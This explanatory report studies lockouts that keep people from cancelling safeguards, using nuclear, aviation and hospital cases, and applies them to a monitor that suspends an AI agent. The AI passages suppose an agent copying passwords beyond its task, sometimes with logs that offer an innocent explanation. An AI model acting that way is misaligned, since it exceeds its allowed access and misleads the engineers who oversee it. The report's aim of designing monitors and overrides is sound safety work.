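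A designer can use the same figures to see how wrong the estimate could be before the plan fails. If the operators act as soon as they are ready, they have to be ready before minute 39 to finish in time. The diagnosis, which should take 18 minutes, could therefore take almost 38. If it takes any longer, the plan fails completely. ONR calls this kind of sudden failure a cliff edge, and considers it good practice to check whether a foreseeable delay could lead to one.

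The 30 minutes are a minimum. If diagnosis is estimated to take longer, the designer has to allow for the longer time. At Three Mile Island, the crew took about 140 minutes after injection started to isolate the leak, so a plan that relied on them to do it at minute 31 would have failed even though it met the rule.

Distance adds to the total. Suppose a worker must open a valve by hand in another building. The control room needs 3 minutes to reach the worker by radio, and the worker needs 8 minutes to get there. ONR wants the designer to allow the full 30 minutes for diagnosis first and then add the rest. The action now ends at minute 48, three minutes too late. The designer could automate the valve or give the plant more time, for example with a bigger tank. ONR does not adopt the IAEA's 60 minutes for such jobs. It accepts that 60 may be a useful assumption early in a design, but warns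 that even this may be too short.

### Tasks that need less time

Some people can act reliably within seconds. ONR's crane driver, for example, can stop the crane without first finding out what is wrong. People evacuating a nuclear chemical plant after an alarm don't need to know the cause either, and ONR accepts that they may be allowed less than 30 minutes if a suitable analysis supports it.

ONR lists the features that may justify a shorter period. The table compares these features for the crane driver, the crew at Three Mile Island, and an engineer deciding whether to lift an AI agent's suspension.

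| Feature | Crane driver | Three Mile Island crew | Engineer with a suspended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already involved in the task | Yes | Partly; they were watching over automatic systems | Usually not; the agent was working alone |
| Clear signal of a fault | Yes | No; about a hundred alarms | Partly; the alert shows which rule the agent broke, but not why |
| Little to decide | Yes; always stop | No; too much water or too little | No; harmful act or false alarm |
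| No competing demands | Yes | No | Often not; colleagues want the work finished |
| Simple action | Yes | Yes; one switch | Yes; one command |
| Information at hand | Yes | No; nothing on the panel showed steam in the reactor | Partly; it may be spread over many logs |
| Clear feedback | Yes; the load stops | No; the level gauge misled them | Often not; harm may appear later |

A task can take a long time even when the action is simple. Turning down the pumps at Three Mile Island took a moment, and so does lifting a suspension. A lock is most useful for tasks like these, where the action takes seconds but the decision takes much longer. Suspending an agent is closer to the crane driver's task. It needs less thinking time than lifting the suspension, because an engineer who sees the agent doing something alarming can usually stop it first and find out why afterwards.

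Designers can also shorten the decision itself. Kozinsky and colleagues described how the nuclear industry was replacing procedures for particular accidents with ones based on symptoms. The newer procedures let operators respond to key readings and look for the cause later, instead of having to identify the accident before they knew which instructions to follow. Dunn's rule for stopping injection likewise did not require a correct explanation of the accident. For a suspended agent, the equivalent might be a short list of facts to confirm, such as whether any password left the company's network. This saves time only if those facts distinguish a false alarm from a dangerous act.

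### What carries over to AI incidents

The reactor figure is both too long and too short for AI incidents, because an agent can do harm in seconds and finding out why it did so can take days.

Suppose an agent could copy a set of passwords and use them within ten seconds. No engineer could notice, understand and respond in that time, so the suspension has to be automatic. ONR requires automatic safeguards against fast faults for the same reason.

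Once the agent is off, people need to act before the suspension itself starts to cause harm. If the agent handles customer orders that can wait three days, the company has a grace period of three days, which is enough for a two-day investigation. If the orders can wait only one day, the company needs another way to handle them while the investigation continues. Letting the agent restart after a day because time has run out would mean deciding before the investigation is finished.

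A fixed 30-minute lock would therefore cover only the initial confusion. It may still help, since a person's first explanation of an alarm may be wrong. But an engineer looking at a paused agent is under different pressure from a reactor crew, so the engineer's errors may fade at a different rate.

When the lock's clock starts matters even more for an agent than for a reactor, which has a crew in the control room day and night. If an agent trips its monitor at 3 a.m., the engineer on call may not open the alert for 25 minutes. A 30-minute lock that began at the suspension would then leave the engineer only 5 minutes to think. It would be better to start the clock when someone confirms they have seen the alert. The lock could then last all night if nobody answers, so this works only if the agent can safely stay off that long.

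The company could measure how long its own staff need by staging suspensions, some for real misconduct and some spurious, and timing how long engineers take to tell them apart. The slower engineers' times would be a better guide than the average, because the lock has to protect against whoever is on call. But like the simulator at Salem-2, staged incidents include only the failures that someone thought to put in, and an agent may do something that nobody rehearsed.

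## Estimating how often people would cancel a safeguard that is right

A lockout prevents harm only when someone would otherwise have cancelled a safeguard that was needed, so the designer has to estimate how often that would happen. For the suspended AI agent, the figure is the share of justified suspensions that engineers would lift too early if they could. Nuclear engineers make this kind of estimate using human reliability analysis, but most of its published figures cover failures to act rather than wrong actions, such as cancelling a needed safeguard.

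### How human reliability analysis works

In human reliability analysis, an analyst lists the mistakes people could make, places them in a model of how an accident develops, and gives each one a probability. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC, Kelly and Boring (2009) trace the method to the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories studied human error in aircraft weapons systems.

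The human error probability is the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task under given conditions. If operators turn the wrong valve 3 times in 1,000 attempts, the probability is 0.003. Analysts then raise or lower the figure to account for performance shaping factors, such as noise, tiredness, poor labels or lack of practice.

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) split a task into steps, estimated the probability of error at each, and then estimated how much one error makes the next more likely. Suppose two engineers must both agree before anyone lifts an agent's suspension, and each would wrongly agree in 1 case in 10. If they judged independently, both would be wrong in 1 case in 100. But the second engineer may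 trust the first. Under the THERP rule for high dependence, if the first is wrong, the second's chance of error is halfway between their usual rate and certainty, which here is (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55. Both are then wrong in 5.5 cases in 100, so requiring a second engineer roughly halves the risk instead of cutting it by a factor of ten.

### Figures for the first minutes

The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first full estimate of the risk from American reactors. Its analysts assumed that people would be of little use just after a large pipe break but would recover over the following hours. The 1983 final edition of the THERP handbook has a more optimistic table, which estimates the chance that a control room team has still not correctly diagnosed a single abnormal event.

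| Time since the event | WASH-1400: chance of error after a large pipe break | THERP: chance that the team has not diagnosed the event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.9 | – |
| 10 minutes | – | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | – | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | – | 0.0001 |
| Several hours | 0.01 | – |

At 30 minutes the two estimates differ by a factor of 100. Part of the gap arises because they describe different situations. A large pipe break is more frightening than a typical abnormal event, and a team may catch one person's error. Even so, a designer who relied on THERP would conclude that nearly all the confusion would pass before a 30-minute lock opened, while one who relied on WASH-1400 would still expect an error in one case in ten at that point.

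SPAR-H, a shorter method that the NRC published in 2005, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for carrying out an action, then adjusts it for stress and available time. High stress doubles the probability, extreme stress multiplies it by 5, and having barely enough time multiplies it by 10. Ample time cuts it to a tenth or less. A diagnosis with barely enough time therefore has an error probability of 0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2 under high stress and 0.5 under extreme stress.

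### Where the numbers come from

There have been too few reactor accidents for any of these figures to be a simple count of what crews did in them. The NRC acknowledged this when it looked for data on how operators respond to the accidents that a plant must withstand. Swain and Guttmann drew on plant records, simulators, the process industries, military data, laboratory tasks and expert opinion. They considered the results good enough for comparing designs and for "gross comparisons among plants".

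Forty years later, NRC researchers were still trying to base the method on better data. According to a 2021 draft by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, about fifty such methods exist worldwide, and many of the older ones lacked a strong basis in data. The resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of the regulator's decisions. The researchers collected error rates from simulators, experiments and several industries, and sorted them into 27 tables. Twenty of the tables cover the effects of conditions such as an unfamiliar situation, unreliable information or stress.

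In the older curves, the chance of error falls as people have more time. The newer IDHEAS methods separate the chance that people run out of time from the chance that they think or act wrongly even with enough time. Suppose the first is 0.05 and the second is 0.1. The chance of failing in at least one of these ways is 1 − (0.95 × 0.9), or 0.145. Giving people much more time, for example with a longer timer on a lock, can bring the first figure close to zero, but the total would still be about 0.1.

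These estimates still require judgement, despite better data. According to the NRC, a panel of experts estimated the probabilities in one of the IDHEAS methods, which covers accidents that begin while a reactor is at power. Results can also depend on who does the analysis. In an NRC study, several teams applied the same method to the same cases, and the NRC identified parts of the methods that analysts used differently. A designer would do well to have two people make the estimate separately and treat any gap between their results as the minimum uncertainty.

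### Failing to act and acting wrongly

A more serious limitation for anyone designing a lock is that the figures mainly concern errors of omission, not the errors of commission that a lockout prevents. The IDHEAS method for reactors at power covers crews carrying out required responses, and the THERP table gives the chance that a team hasn't diagnosed the problem by the time it needs to respond.

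There is no fixed factor for converting omission figures into the risk of a wrongful cancellation. A crew that has no idea what is happening may leave everything alone, which does no harm if the safeguard is already running. In that case the omission figures overstate the risk. A crew with a mistaken but convincing explanation may cancel the safeguard within minutes, and then the figures may understate the risk.

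Swain and Guttmann included errors of commission, but their tables cover mistakes such as operating the wrong switch or misreading a dial. The tables don't give a rate at which trained people deliberately turn off emergency cooling because they think the plant doesn't need it, so a designer has to look for that rate in operating history.

### Fourteen wrongful bypasses

A 1995 NRC review found 14 events in the previous 41 months in which people had inappropriately bypassed or defeated safety features, according to the agency's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000). That is about one every three months across roughly 110 American reactors. By then, every plant had changed its procedures, training and equipment in response to Three Mile Island.

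A lock designer needs to know how often people cancel when they have the chance, which can't be worked out from the count of 14 alone. Hodges (1994), in *Request for Review and Comments*, made this objection to what was apparently a draft of the review, asking what fraction of all opportunities to bypass a safety feature the events represented. Crews would have wrongly used 10 percent of their opportunities if they had 140, but only 1 percent if they had 1,400.

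Another NRC figure allows a very rough estimate. The NRC studied 17 events from 1990 to 1992 in depth and estimated that these were a quarter to a third of the events that significantly challenged crews over two and a half years. At that rate, there would have been about 70 to 90 such events in 41 months, and 14 bypasses would be 15 to 20 percent of them. This calculation makes two doubtful assumptions, that the two periods were alike and that every bypass happened during a challenging event. It also leaves out any bypass that plants failed to report. It suggests only that wrongful bypasses were not extremely rare when crews were in difficulty.

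Hodges also quoted a passage in the draft that helps explain why operators use these controls. Many safeguards don't automatically control water level or flow once they have started. Because they are large enough for the worst accident, they may do harm in a minor one unless an operator steps in. Crews therefore get regular practice in turning safeguards down for good reasons. A safeguard that regulated itself would give them fewer reasons to interfere and would be easier to lock.

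Even a perfect lock would prevent only a minority of human errors. NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002) covers 37 events involving 270 human errors. Errors made beforehand, such as poor maintenance or a known fault that nobody fixed, outnumbered errors made during the response by four to one. In Kelly and Boring's breakdown, the most common problem during the response was command and control, meaning how the crew directed and coordinated its work. It came up 14 times, compared with 7 for incorrect operator actions.

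### Crystal River, 1991

One well-documented bypass happened at Crystal River 3 in Florida, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Just before 3 a.m. on 8 December 1991, while the crew was starting up the plant, the pressure in the reactor's circuit began to fall slowly. A valve had stuck partly open and was spraying water into the pressurizer, which condensed steam and lowered the pressure. The panel lights showed the valve as closed.

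*Onsite Analysis of the Human Factors of an Event at Crystal River* (Meyer, 1992) reconstructs what the crew did. They considered and rejected a leaking relief valve, leaks inside and outside the containment building, and faulty heaters as causes of the falling pressure. One operator thought the water was cooling and shrinking, so the crew raised the reactor's power. The pressure kept falling, and after 18 minutes the reactor shut itself down at 1,800 psi.

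Emergency injection was due to start at about 1,500 psi. At 1,650 psi an operator bypassed the automatic signal, expecting the crew to regain control of the pressure soon. The control room supervisor had not approved the bypass and did not know about it. The shift's technical adviser was in the room and did not question it. The crew removed the bypass about six minutes later, at 1,550 psi, after managers who were there for the startup noticed it. Injection started immediately and the pressure recovered. The crew stopped the underlying fault about an hour later by closing another valve in the spray line.

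There was no leak and no damage, but the bypass was still a mistake because the crew did not know why the pressure was falling, and a small leak could have looked the same. Silver (1992) sent the plant's owner an NRC memo, *Analysis of Human Factors in the December 8, 1991 Event*. The greatest concern it raised was that operators had not retained the lesson of Three Mile Island.

A lock that took effect only when the safeguard started would not have stopped the operator in this case, who blocked the safeguard before then. The plant had written guidance on when to stop injection but none on when to bypass the signal beforehand, and operators were used to using the bypass switch during normal cooldowns. To prevent the bypass here, a lock would have had to distinguish a planned cooldown from an unexplained fall in pressure.

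Other plants besides Crystal River also lacked such rules. In an incident involving the water-cleaning system of a boiling water reactor, the NRC found that the alarm instructions gave no criteria for using the keys that bypass safety signals. Afterwards the shift engineer simply told his crew not to bypass the signals. People can also disable more than they intend. NRC's *Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety System Actuation Signals* (1978) describes two cases in which operators overrode a signal so that they could ventilate the containment building. The override also disabled the automatic closing of the ventilation valves, and the control room had no continuous indication that this function was disabled.

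### Why competent crews do it

The NRC developed ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) largely to account for errors like these. *Philosophy of ATHEANA*, by Bley, Kolaczkowski and colleagues, starts from the premise that operators act logically on their understanding of the plant. Misleading instruments, unusual conditions and gaps in training can make that understanding wrong, and a crew acting logically may then shut down equipment it needs.

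Older methods estimate how likely a random error is in a typical accident. With ATHEANA, the analyst looks for an error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and human factors that makes an error very likely. In the serious accidents that Bley and colleagues reviewed, the plant was behaving outside the expected range, and the crew did not understand why, did not recognise signs of its true condition, and got no help from the procedures. The first hour at Crystal River was the same, except that the right instruction did exist, in a later part of a procedure that the crew had stopped reading.

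Bley and colleagues trace many of these errors to the way experienced people diagnose problems, which is by matching what they see to a familiar pattern. This is fast and usually right, but an unusual event may look almost the same as a common one. Once people have settled on an explanation, they may also refuse to believe evidence against it. Instructors told the NRC that they can reliably make operators fail in a simulator by combining the right plant conditions with the right expectations.

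This account fits the cases well, but it comes mostly from accidents and near misses, and anyone working backwards from a failure is likely to find conditions that seem to explain it. To learn how strongly a context forces an error, researchers would also need to study crews who faced similar conditions and responded correctly. Some evidence about such crews comes from the NRC, which recorded 38 simulator runs of two difficult emergencies. In several runs, the crew's own reasoning dealt with problems that the procedures didn't fully cover. The ability to depart from procedures therefore makes plants safer in some emergencies and puts them at greater risk in others.

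### Whether false alarms train people to override

Crews may learn from unneeded injections to cancel needed ones. NRC's *Issue 8* reports that operators usually ended an unneeded injection 1 to 8 minutes after it began, once they had checked other instruments. They had reason to hurry because the injected water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons, and the crew has to remove it before the reactor can restart.

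After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to adopt specific conditions for stopping injection. Yet crews stopped it in less than two minutes at Surry 2 in August 1980 and at H. B. Robinson in January 1981. The NRC doubted that this was long enough to check the conditions thoroughly.

An analysis of the Robinson event explained how a crew could have the new rules and not use them. The rules were part of the emergency procedure for a leak, which operators would open only after deciding that the injection was not spurious. They had no written test for deciding this, so they relied on the judgement and experience that the rules were meant to replace. The same problem could arise at an AI company that wrote strict rules for lifting a suspension but let engineers skip them for anything they considered a false alarm.

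Operators can have good reason to expect a false alarm. Suppose 19 out of 20 injections at a plant are unneeded. An operator who assumes that every injection is unneeded, without checking, will be right 95 percent of the time but will cancel every injection that is needed. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge whether people can be trusted with an override, and the designer should look separately at the cases in which the safeguard was right.

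No one has proven that spurious actuations caused any particular wrongful cancellation. The NRC called the effect "difficult to quantify", and a quick stop could equally reflect skill, as it seems to have done at Salem-1. The NRC stopped tracking the problem as a separate issue because its wider programme to improve emergency procedures already covered it. It did note that the owner of Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania had proposed to reduce unneeded injections by simplifying the signals that start them, a remedy that needs no lock.

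### The wrong buttons at Davis-Besse

People can also cancel a safeguard by mistake while trying to start it. On 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant lost its normal supply of water to the steam generators. The emergency supply would have started automatically, but an operator decided to start it early and pressed the wrong pair of buttons. They signalled that the steam pipes had broken, not that the steam generators were low on water. The control system responded as designed to a broken pipe and shut off the emergency water to both steam generators.

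The crew noticed within about a minute and reset the system. By then both emergency pumps had tripped because they were running too fast, and the closed valves would not reopen from the control room. Staff ran to the equipment, opened the valves by hand and restarted the pumps. Others started a small electric pump that was not part of the automatic response. Water began to flow again after about 12 minutes, and the core was not damaged.

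The trouble was that similar buttons on the same panel had opposite effects on the emergency water. A lock that held every manual command until it was complete would have made this worse by keeping the water shut off. A single control for the whole safeguard, like the one the AEC had asked for, would have served the operator better. The rescue also depended on people reaching and working the equipment by hand, which a lock that extended to the valves themselves would have prevented.

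After the event, the NRC considered whether the technical adviser who supports the shift supervisor should be in or near the control room instead of on call. A survey a year later found only three plants without an adviser on shift. Having an adviser on shift did not prevent the later bypass at Crystal River, where the adviser was present throughout and did not object.

### Whether people panic

None of the reactor cases involved panic in the ordinary sense of acting without thinking. The crews at Three Mile Island and Crystal River had reasons for what they did, and the operator at Davis-Besse made a slip while trying to help. Sociologists who study disasters, beginning with Enrico Quarantelli in the 1950s, have found that people rarely flee blindly. In fires and floods, they more often lose time looking for information or helping one another.

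However, Swain and Guttmann based their estimate for extreme stress partly on military experiments by Mitchell Berkun, in which soldiers wrongly believed they were in danger. In one experiment, about a third of the new recruits fled instead of doing what would have brought rescue. Reactor operators are much better trained, and the danger they face is usually less immediate, so the result probably overstates how often operators would lose control of themselves.

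Trained people perform worse when startled or surprised. Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Each pilot recovered from a stall, in which the wings lose lift, once when expecting it and once without warning. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery steps they had practised when the stall was unexpected. They still tried to recover the aircraft, so their response was not irrational.

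Drivers who press the wrong pedal come closest to what people usually mean by panic. The psychologist Richard Schmidt, who studied how people control their movements, explained the error in 1989. A driver means to brake but steps on the accelerator. The car surges forward, and the driver, sure of being on the brake, presses harder and can keep pressing for several seconds. A 2012 study for the US road safety agency found more than 2,000 such crashes in five years of North Carolina police records, with the youngest and oldest drivers over-represented.

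A lock suits pedal errors very well because sensors can detect the obstacle, a stationary car is usually safe, and the driver needs only a few seconds to notice the mistake. UN Regulation No. 175, which countries agreed in 2024, sets requirements for systems that control acceleration after a pedal error. In its test, a car stands 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle and the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 kilometres an hour and at least 30 percent slower than it would have without the system.

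Deliberate cancellations have few of these features. The crew at Crystal River had worked on the problem for more than 18 minutes before one of them bypassed the safeguard. A lock of a minute or two would stop a startled reflex but would not prevent a decision like that one.

### Putting an estimate together

A designer can combine all this by estimating misleading situations separately from ordinary ones. Let *m* be the share of justified actuations in which the evidence points people towards the wrong conclusion, *q* the chance that they cancel in such a case, and *s* the chance that they cancel in an ordinary case. The chance that they cancel a safeguard that is right is then:

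*m* × *q* + (1 − *m*) × *s*

The company with the suspended agent can serve as an example, with invented figures. Suppose the evidence is misleading in 1 justified suspension in 20, for example because the agent's own logs contain an innocent explanation for copying the passwords. Engineers lift half of these suspensions too early, and 2 percent of the others. Overall, they lift 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.044 of justified suspensions too early, or about 4 in 100. More than half of these are cases with misleading evidence. If the evidence were misleading in 1 justified suspension in 5, engineers would lift almost 12 in 100 too early.

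The company can estimate *q* and *s* by staging suspensions, but it needs a fair number of them. If engineers correctly leave the suspension in place in all 30 ordinary tests, the true rate of wrongful lifting could still be as high as about 10 percent, because engineers with that rate would still get all 30 right about 4 percent of the time. The tests should also arrive among the usual false alarms, without warning and sometimes at night, because engineers who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful than usual.

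The value of *m* is harder to estimate, because the test designers decide how many of the tests are misleading. The company can get some guidance from past incidents by checking whether suspensions it lifted were justified after all. Until it has enough of these cases, the designer should use a range for *m* and see whether the decision to lock changes within it.

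## Estimating how often the safeguard itself is wrong

In the worked example, engineers lifted about 4 in 100 justified suspensions too early. A lock would prevent those mistakes, but it would also apply to every unjustified suspension, and there may be many more of these. Unjustified suspensions are the best argument for keeping an override, because a person can look at evidence that the safeguard does not measure.

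### Three ways to fail

A safeguard can fail to act when there is danger, or act when there is none (a spurious actuation). It can also act as its designers intended, but in a situation they did not foresee, where the action does harm.

The monitor that suspends an AI agent for copying passwords could be wrong in all three ways. It might miss the copying. It might suspend an agent whose task required the passwords, because nobody had updated the task description. Or it might correctly detect unauthorised copying by an agent that was moving passwords off a server an intruder had just entered. The suspension would then leave the passwords where the intruder could take them.

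If the safeguard fails to act, people have nothing to cancel, so a lock on cancelling matters only when the safeguard acts without cause or in a situation nobody foresaw.

These last two failures can be hard to tell apart. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes hospital software that reminds staff to check which medicines a patient takes at home. The reminder appears wrongly if a doctor starts the check before the pharmacist has finished. To the doctor this is a false alarm, but the software is working as designed. Its designers assumed that staff would always work in a certain order, and a more accurate sensor would not correct that assumption.

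### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose danger is present in 1 case in 1,000, and a safeguard's detector catches every danger but raises a false alarm in 1 of every 100 safe cases. In 100,000 cases, the safeguard will actuate for all 100 dangerous cases and for 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 100 of the 1,099 actuations, or about 9 percent, are justified.

This detector gives the right answer in 99 percent of cases, but it is usually wrong when it acts because safe cases far outnumber dangerous ones. The table shows how the share of justified actuations changes with the two rates, assuming the detector still catches every danger.

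| How common danger is | False alarm in 1 safe case in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

If a company ran 1,000 agent tasks a day at the rates in the first example, its monitor would suspend about 11 of them, 10 wrongly. With a 30-minute lock, the company would lose five hours of agent work a day to those 10 suspensions, even if an engineer could see from the logs within a minute that nothing was wrong. That loss might still be acceptable if the one correct suspension prevented something serious enough.

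Adding a second detector can greatly reduce false alarms. If two detectors each raise a false alarm in 1 safe case in 100, and their errors are independent, both will do so in 1 safe case in 10,000. A safeguard that activates only when both agree would then be justified in 91 percent of its activations, if neither detector misses a danger. The second detector helps less if it uses the same sensor as the first or relies on the same mistaken assumption.

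Hospitals have measured these rates for software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarises the results. In one review of 17 studies, 8 to 83 percent of alerts were clinically relevant. The share was higher when the software took account of the patient's other illnesses and test results. In another review of 23 studies, clinicians overrode 46 to 96 percent of alerts, and 29 to 100 percent of those overrides were appropriate. These ranges are too wide for a designer to borrow a typical figure, so the designer has to measure the safeguard in question.

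One way to estimate the false-alarm rate is to run the detector silently, record when it would have acted, and have someone check each of those cases. If false alarms are rare, this takes a lot of tasks. Thirty faultless staged suspensions could rule out only error rates above about 10 percent. By the same reasoning, it would take about 30,000 safe tasks without a false alarm for the company to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of situation that came up while it was running.

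### When the automatic trip failed at Salem

At the Salem-1 reactor, where crews had been right to stop unneeded injections, a safeguard later failed to act. On 25 February 1983, the reactor was starting up at 12 percent power when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system signalled for a reactor trip. Two breakers should have opened and cut the power that held up the control rods, but both stayed closed. Operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, according to the NRC.

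The breakers had also failed three days earlier, when operators had to trip the reactor by hand too. NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* attributes both failures to worn relays that staff had not maintained properly. An NRC staff paper, *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, describes this as the first time an American commercial reactor had failed to trip automatically on a valid signal. The reactor's low power on both occasions helped prevent damage. In a worse case, a failure to trip could burst the reactor's cooling circuit and melt the core.

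Operators could trip the reactor at any time. Their switch worked because it also powered a second release device in each breaker, which the automatic signal did not use. The NRC later required plants of this type to connect the automatic signal to that device as well. Locking operators out of all the trip controls, rather than only preventing them from cancelling a trip, could have been disastrous.

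### Nine seconds without spoilers at Warsaw

A lockout contributed to the crash of Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The University of Bielefeld (1996) published a copy of the official Polish report.

An A320 slows down after landing using wheel brakes, thrust reversers that redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift and put more weight on the wheels. Opening the reversers or ground spoilers in the air is dangerous. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. As a safeguard, the A320 kept both devices shut until sensors showed that the aircraft was on the ground.

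The reversers needed a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on the landing gear on each side. The spoilers needed either that or wheels on both sides turning at more than 72 knots (133 kilometres an hour).

The crew landed about 20 knots faster than normal, in heavy rain and with a strong tailwind. They had added speed because other pilots had warned of sudden changes in the wind. They were also leaning the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left wheels touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. About five seconds before the left wheels touched, the pilots had set the reverser levers to maximum, thinking the aircraft was fully down, but the reversers stayed shut.

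For those nine seconds the crew could not use the spoilers or reversers. The investigators wrote that even in an emergency a crew was "unable to override the lock-out". The wheel brakes were not locked out. In their normal mode they waited for the wheels to spin fast enough, which took about four seconds more, but the crew could have switched to a mode that did not wait. Few pilots would think to do that in the middle of a landing.

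The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, since the pilots could have abandoned the landing, but found that the design had also limited their ability to brake.

The lockout may still have turned a bad landing into a crash. The aircraft covered 755 metres during the nine seconds, more than a quarter of the runway. If it had slowed from first contact at the average rate it achieved later, it would have stopped just before the end of the runway. This estimate is rough because braking works less well while the wings still carry much of the aircraft's weight.

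The sensors correctly detected that the left wheels were off the ground, but the designers had not allowed for an aircraft needing to brake with only one side down. A better test of whether the aircraft had landed would have been safer than an unrestricted override, which would have brought back the danger of pilots opening a reverser in flight.

### False data on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, reports that at least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

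The aircraft's computers were responding to a stall that was not happening. They monitor the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and push the nose down if that angle becomes large enough to risk a stall. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees, but one of the three units that measure it was sending brief false readings of 50.6 degrees.

The designers had planned for false readings. The computers compared the three units, and if one of the two they normally used disagreed with the others, they used a stored value instead of new readings for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single false reading, but on this flight a second one arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, and the computers accepted it. They averaged it with the correct reading from another unit and got about 26 degrees, enough to trigger two protections at once.

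The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but for about 1.8 seconds this had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less sharply, and the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. Each lockout ended when the computers stopped using the false value. The aircraft lost 690 feet the first time and 400 feet the second.

An override would probably have prevented few of the injuries, because the first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds and people need part of that time to react. Better data checks would have prevented the injuries, and Airbus later redesigned the software to include them.

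Testing was unlikely to have revealed the fault. It went undetected through design reviews, a safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s, and this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. Under the certification rules, a failure with effects this serious was acceptable if it happened no more than about once in 10 million flight hours, so the design met the standard despite the accident.

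### Repeated commands on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a similar false reading: Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board. Both crews had ways to override the safeguard, so neither accident involved a lockout.

The safeguard on the Boeing 737 MAX was the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack seemed too high, it pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and in both accidents that sensor gave false readings.

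The pilots had three possible ways to resist:

- Pulling back on the control column raised the nose but did not stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back would have stopped the stabiliser from moving the wrong way.
- Thumb switches on the control column stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back. If the reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.
- Two cutout switches between the pilots disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, and with it MCAS, for as long as the pilots wanted.

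According to the Indonesian investigators, the Lion Air captain used the thumb switches to counter MCAS more than 20 times. He did not use the cutout switches, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. MCAS pushed the nose down again after each correction, and the crew lost control soon after the captain handed the aircraft to his first officer.

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but these also disconnected the motor they needed to reverse MCAS's earlier movement of the stabiliser. They tried to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which was too hard to turn at their speed. The flight recorder shows electric commands to the stabiliser again about half a minute before the crash, so the crew had apparently switched the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

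An override therefore helps only if people know about it, it keeps working after they let go, and it leaves them able to repair the damage. Locking the cutout switches would have made matters worse. The day before the Lion Air accident, another crew flying the same aircraft had the same fault, used the switches, and landed safely in Jakarta.

### A drug alert tested with a control group

Accident reports can't show how much good a lock does on days when nothing goes wrong. To measure that, researchers need to compare similar people working with and without it. The medical researcher Brian Strom and his colleagues did this in a randomised trial of a drug alert, published in 2010. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how it worked.

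The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. But some need both, and according to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, about 300 patients a year still received the combination after the trial.

The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In one, the ordering system blocked the second drug unless the clinician phoned the pharmacy or stated that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop" because an override was possible but deliberately inconvenient. In the other, the system let the order through and a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

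The block made clinicians more likely to give up the order. After 111 of 194 alerts (57 percent), they did not enter it again within 10 minutes. In the other group, where the computer silently recorded when the alert would have appeared, the same was true in 20 of 148 cases (13.5 percent). The difference narrowed after the first three months but did not disappear.

The block also delayed treatment that four patients needed. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no sign that the delays had injured any of them, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months, one month early. The board had first hesitated to approve the trial because it was so sure the block would work that withholding it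 from a control group seemed unethical.

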